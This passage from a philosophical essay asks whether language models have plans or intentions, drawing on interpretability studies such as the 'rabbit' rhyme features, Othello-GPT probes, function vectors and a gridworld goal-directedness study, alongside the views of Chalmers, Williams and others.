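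One of Goldstein and Levinstein's main examples is Othello-GPT, a model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello without giving it the rules or a board. A probe, which is a classifier trained on the model's internal activity, classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers edited that activity to change a square, the model's moves changed to fit the altered board. The model also did equally well in games that began with an opening move left out of its training. Other researchers have since suggested that it picks moves using thousands of narrow rules. Goldstein and Levinstein take such results to mean that a model's representations can be real but very complex and sensitive to context.

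A planned rhyme, unlike a board position, doesn't exist yet when the model represents it, and this affects how the state gets its content. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, finds two ideas in many theories of content. One is that a state represents what it carries information about, as a neuron that fires at vertical edges represents vertical edges. The other is that a state represents what it leads the system to act on or seek out. Theories increasingly use both. The second idea has to explain most of a plan's content, because the outcome hasn't happened yet and so can't have caused the state.

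Ward (2026) proposes more specifically that treating behavior-shaping states as representations helps to explain how a system achieves a particular outcome despite variation inside or outside it. By this standard, the "rabbit" features should not only make the word "rabbit" more likely but also keep the line heading for it when something disrupts the line. The injection experiments provide some evidence of this, since one feature could bring very different poems to the same ending. Researchers could test it more directly by forcing an awkward word into the middle of the line and seeing whether the model still ended the line with "rabbit".

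Chalmers adds that finding concepts isn't enough. If *kill* and *humans* are active in a model, the content could be "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans", and either could belong to a goal, a belief or a supposition. The lists of words in the workspace study had the same problem. Chalmers would like researchers to build a thought logger, a system that lists a model's attitudes as the model works. For a model playing chess, the log might contain the goal of winning, a judgment that a certain move will probably win, and then the goal of making that move.

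Existing methods are far from achieving this, especially for goals. To train a probe, researchers need to know the right answers in advance, which is easy when the answer is the state of a board and hard when it is a model's goal. They can also train a network to find features, as in the couplet experiment. One such network for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million units, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers amplified that unit, the model kept bringing up the bridge. But the unit corresponds to a concept, not to a belief or a goal. Models that reason in writing produce sentences, some of which state goals, but these sentences are often inaccurate about what led to the answer.

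The "rabbit" features have the same limitation as the bridge unit. Our only reason for assigning them the content "this line will end in 'rabbit'" is what they do at the newline. So even the claim that they represent an outcome depends partly on a theory on which a state's effects determine its content.

### Playing the role of a plan

"Intention-like representations in language models?", a paper by the philosopher Iwan Williams, compares internal states with human intentions. Williams explains the comparison in *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*, an episode of the AITEC Philosophy Podcast. He looks for the five marks of intention drawn from Bratman's work in two kinds of state. One is the output feature, such as the "rabbit" feature.

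The other is the function vector. If a prompt reads "rich, poor, young, old, big, small, up", a language model will usually continue with "down". Eric Todd and colleagues, in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2024), looked for what carries the task of finding opposites. They took the components that mattered most, averaged each one's output over many examples, and added the averages together to get a function vector. When they inserted this vector while a model was reading only the word "common", the model answered "rare".

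Williams's verdicts are mixed:

| Condition | What intentions are like | How the two kinds of state do |
|---|---|---|
| Directive function | They have the job of making the world match their content | Some evidence, depending on what "function" means |
| Distance in time | They can concern the far future | Fairly good, with effects at least ten tokens ahead |
| Abstraction | They can leave details open | Fairly good |
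| Commitment | They settle what to do, fit together and resist reconsideration | Weakest |
| Planning | They lead to further intentions about means and rule out conflicting ones | Fairly good, with reservations |

He concludes that these states resemble intentions in some ways but not others, and he doubts that the question "Do language models have intentions?" has a simple answer.

Function vectors may be less abstract than the table suggests. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted them from questions in different formats, such as open-ended and multiple-choice. Vectors for the same concept were nearly orthogonal across formats, meaning that they pointed in almost unrelated directions in the model's activity. By contrast, someone who intends to find the opposite of "up" has the same intention whether or not the question lists options. The researchers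 also found other vectors that were more stable across formats.

The doubt about directive function comes from how models learn. In the first stage of training, a model predicts the next token of texts people have already written, and its predictions don't affect what comes next. A state for "rabbit" would survive this stage because it helps predict a poet's ending, much like the list Anscombe's detective makes as he follows the shopper. Other kinds of training reward text the model writes itself, and there the state could survive because it helps produce a good ending. Williams therefore thinks that directing output may be the proper function of such states (what training selected them for) in some models, and only a convenient side effect in others.

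A rhyme the model doesn't use can still influence how it completes the line, which makes it look as if the model hasn't committed to one rhyme. In the carrot couplet, for example, "habit" was active alongside "rabbit". Friedman and Duede reply that the second rhyme might be a fallback. People who have made up their minds often keep an alternative open, and this affects how they carry out their original plan. If Ana has decided to hold a party in the garden, she may put the tables near the back door in case it rains.

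The experiment doesn't show which interpretation is right. When researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit", which we would expect whether it had a fallback or hadn't decided. The interpretations differ about what should happen without suppression, which researchers could test by restarting the model from the newline many times. If a third of the lines ended in "habit", it would be hard to maintain that the model had settled on "rabbit". Researchers could also add weak reasons to prefer "habit" and see whether the model switches, because someone committed to a plan doesn't reconsider it for every slight advantage.

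Friedman and Duede argue more generally that only behavior across many contexts can rule out rival explanations of an internal state. For the purposes of a trial, a lawyer may accept that her client is honest without believing it. Acceptance and belief could have the same effects in court, so we would learn more about what she believes by seeing whether she lends him money. A probe that detects what a model treats as true could easily fail to distinguish the two states.

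They also cite research on weakly electric fish. Scientists had studied how these fish respond to electrical signals that cover the whole body. By watching the fish hunt, the scientists learned that such signals mostly come from other fish, whereas prey produce signals that cover a smaller area. When they tested these smaller signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

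This shows that researchers can use behavior to work out where to look, but that they learn more when they then look inside the model. Behavior across contexts can't decide the matter alone either, since Block's lookup table could behave well in all of them. In one of Friedman and Duede's own examples, language models that had read or debated about an issue changed both their stated views and their choices, for instance about single-use plastics. Friedman and Duede point out that we can report this without supposing that the models believe anything. The result is therefore useful for deciding how far to trust a model, but it doesn't help us find out whether a model has beliefs or plans.

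Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever are more dismissive of mechanistic evidence. They argue that language models have beliefs and desires because the models can answer questions and make suggestions. According to Friedman and Duede, they also hold that mechanistic results are neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting mental states. They imagine a "Chomsky module" that constrains what a brain does without being directly involved in its neural circuits. Researchers who recorded only neurons firing would never find the module, but they would need it to explain the brain's behavior.

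A language model can't contain a module that is separate from its computations, although it could contain one so spread out that current methods miss it. The example is therefore another reason not to conclude from a failure to find a plan that a model has none. We knew about people's plans long before anyone recorded a neuron, so mechanistic evidence isn't necessary in the human case. It also isn't sufficient if the argument from a mechanism to a plan needs a linking premise. But it can still be evidence, just as fingerprints can help decide a burglary case without being necessary or sufficient.

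### A study that combines behavior and internal activity

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined both kinds of evidence in one system. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, navigate one step at a time to a goal square on grids that it read as text. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open floors to mazes.

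The model mostly behaved as if it wanted to reach the goal. On average, about 87% of its moves were the best available, though this fell to 67% in the most maze-like grids. It did equally well when the researchers rotated or reflected a grid or swapped the start and the goal. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

The model's behaviour was less consistently directed at one goal when the researchers removed the door and left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. The researchers suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

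They then used a probe to reconstruct the grid from the model's activity. Only about 70% of the squares in these maps were correct, but the maps placed the model and the goal less than two steps, on average, from their true positions. This let the researchers check whether the model's mistakes made sense given its own map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the map. This suggests that in many cases the model was pursuing the goal using an inaccurate map, even though its behavior alone would look like evidence that it wasn't pursuing the goal.

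This figure is limited evidence for three reasons. An imprecise map will make some bad moves look reasonable by chance. The model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the map (87% against 82.5%), so the model was probably using information that the probe missed. In the most maze-like grids, where finding a route takes the most planning, the map accounted for only 37.4% of the mistakes.

To look for plans, the researchers also trained a decoder to predict the next ten moves all at once, so that it couldn't base later predictions on earlier ones. GPT-OSS-20B writes out its reasoning before it acts. The decoder got the first move right 41.5% of the time from the model's activity just before the reasoning, and 66.5% of the time from activity just after it. The earlier activity was better for predicting longer sequences, and from it the decoder got all of the first five moves right 7.3%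 of the time. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time for one move and about 0.1% for five. But routes often continue in a straight line, so a decoder using only the rough direction of the goal would also beat random guessing.

It is unclear whether the model uses the information that the researchers decoded. They replaced some of its activity with activity from a grid with the model or the goal in a different place. The swap changed the model's choices only when they made it in every layer at once, and only at the tokens that described the grid or the token just before the move. Changing a single layer at the kind of tokens the probes had read from had no effect. The study has much better behavioral evidence of a goal than the couplet experiment, but much weaker evidence that a particular internal state guides the model. An experiment would provide strong evidence of both if editing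 the goal's position on the internal map made the model head for a different square.

### Whether playing the role is enough

If a state met all five of Williams's conditions, a follower of Fodor would conclude that the system had an intention, while a follower of Dennett's intentional stance would say that the inner state doesn't directly matter. Millière and Buckner (2026) point out in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that researchers often leave such assumptions unstated, even though the assumptions determine which evidence counts as relevant.

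Goldstein and Levinstein think that on either view a system needs fairly stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence for these inconclusive. As evidence for them, they cite agents that write software, which break a large goal into smaller ones, test their work and try again when a plan fails. The evidence against them is that users set the agents' goals, each session starts without memories of earlier ones, and small changes in a prompt can produce very different behavior. An agent's apparent goals may also be a patchwork of tendencies from different stages of training and from its instructions.

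Some of these points are weaker than others, since an employee who takes on a manager's project can still have her own plan for finishing it, and a man with amnesia can still plan his lunch. Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as potentially the most serious threat, and that seems right, because a state that leads to an outcome under one wording of a request but not under another may not play a plan's role at all. But this would be a reason to reject the claim that the state plays that role, not a reason to reject the linking premise.

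Chalmers hopes for a general theory that would supply linking premises for all attitudes by stating the conditions under which a system believes, wants or intends any given thing. In 1974, David Lewis asked how we could get from all the physical facts about an imaginary man called Karl to what he believes, what he desires and what his words mean. For an AI model, we would start from its computations and relevant facts about its surroundings. The surroundings matter because, on the most popular theories, they partly determine what a state represents. If so, two models with identical activity could have different plans, and the role that the linking premise mentions can't be entirely internal.

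Nobody has a complete theory of this kind. Meanwhile, Chalmers suggests that researchers use generalized attitudes, which don't require a mind. In this sense, a thermostat has the goal of keeping the room at 70 degrees. If "plan" has a similarly generalized sense, the linking premise is true by definition. Researchers can then use the word to predict and explain what a model does without first settling whether it has a mind.

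The conclusion is then correspondingly weaker, and Chalmers keeps this project separate from finding out whether AI systems have genuine beliefs and desires. A generalized plan doesn't show that the model intended to write "rabbit", just as the thermostat's goal doesn't show that it would like the room to be warmer.

### Which whole has the plan

In the sentence "The model had a plan", "the model" could mean the trained network, which is the fixed set of numbers that training produces. One network can serve many conversations at once, and it may be leading up to the word "rabbit" in one, writing about a green meadow in another and trying to win at chess in a third. If all these plans belonged to the network, many would be unrelated and some would conflict, so they wouldn't fit together as a person's intentions do.

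The network also stays the same throughout a line of verse, whereas the "rabbit" features are active only while it processes a particular text. Chalmers distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given time, which a neural network would encode in its activity, from standing attitudes, which it would encode in its weights. The network might therefore have a standing tendency to prepare rhymes without having the plan to end this line on "rabbit".

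The computer that runs the model is no better a candidate. As Chalmers notes in the podcast episode *When we talk to AI, what are we talking to?*, companies run language models on distributed cloud infrastructure. Different machines may therefore handle successive parts of one conversation. Given the same text and weights, any of them would produce practically the same activity at the newline, including the "rabbit" state.

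Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, concludes that we talk to virtual entities, each bound to the memory of one conversation. He calls them quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which leaves open whether they have genuine minds. He compares them with the characters in the television series *Severance*, who have an operation that separates their memories of work from their memories of home, so that each becomes something like two people who share a body. Congdon (2025) objects in the blog post *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that Chalmers concentrates on the mechanics of these interactions and leaves out experience. That omission is serious if we want to know whether there is anyone there to talk to, but less serious if we only want to know what has a plan, unless planning requires experience.

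A language model looks more stable if we treat a single conversation as the whole system. Goldstein and Levinstein consider the idea that each session produces a separate agent, so that the one playing chess wants to win and has no interest in poetry. Differences between sessions would then be differences between agents, not inconsistencies within one. The text of the conversation also becomes part of the system. This makes sense for agents that write a list of steps and follow it, because that text is part of what guides them.

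If the agent lasts for only one conversation, it has less opportunity to form long-term plans or to resist reconsidering them. A user can also split the conversation in two by going back to the end of the first line and asking for a new second line. Both continuations start from the same activity at the newline. If one ends on "rabbit" and the other on "habit", it is hard to say whether one agent planned to say "rabbit" or two agents shared a plan that only one carried out.

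People who say that Claude planned a rhyme may instead mean the assistant character. Companies train their models to write as a particular assistant, but the same network can also write as other characters, such as a butler who plans to poison a duke. In the butler's story, a state in the network that represents the poisoning might shape the earlier scenes so that they lead up to it. The butler plans the poisoning only within the story, and he doesn't choose the words. If anything outside the story has a plan, the plan is to write about a poisoning.

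If the assistant is a character in the same sense as the butler, a state that causes words to appear on the screen can be its plan only in a fiction. If "the assistant" means whatever produces the replies in this conversation, it is the same thing as Chalmers's virtual entity. Some plans might still depend on the character. Researchers could test this by having a model write couplets as the assistant, as a pirate and as an anonymous poet. If the same features prepared the ending each time, the plan for the rhyme would depend little on the character. A plan to warn the user before deleting a file might depend on it much more.

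Experiments like this can show where a state has its effects, but not which system we should treat as the agent. Researchers could always choose a system small enough for the state to play the role of a plan in it, just as a company's legal department can have a plan to sue that the company doesn't share. They therefore need a reason to treat the system as a single agent other than having found the state in it. For a conversation, the reason might be that later replies take account of what the user and the model said earlier. Researchers can check this before looking for any plan.
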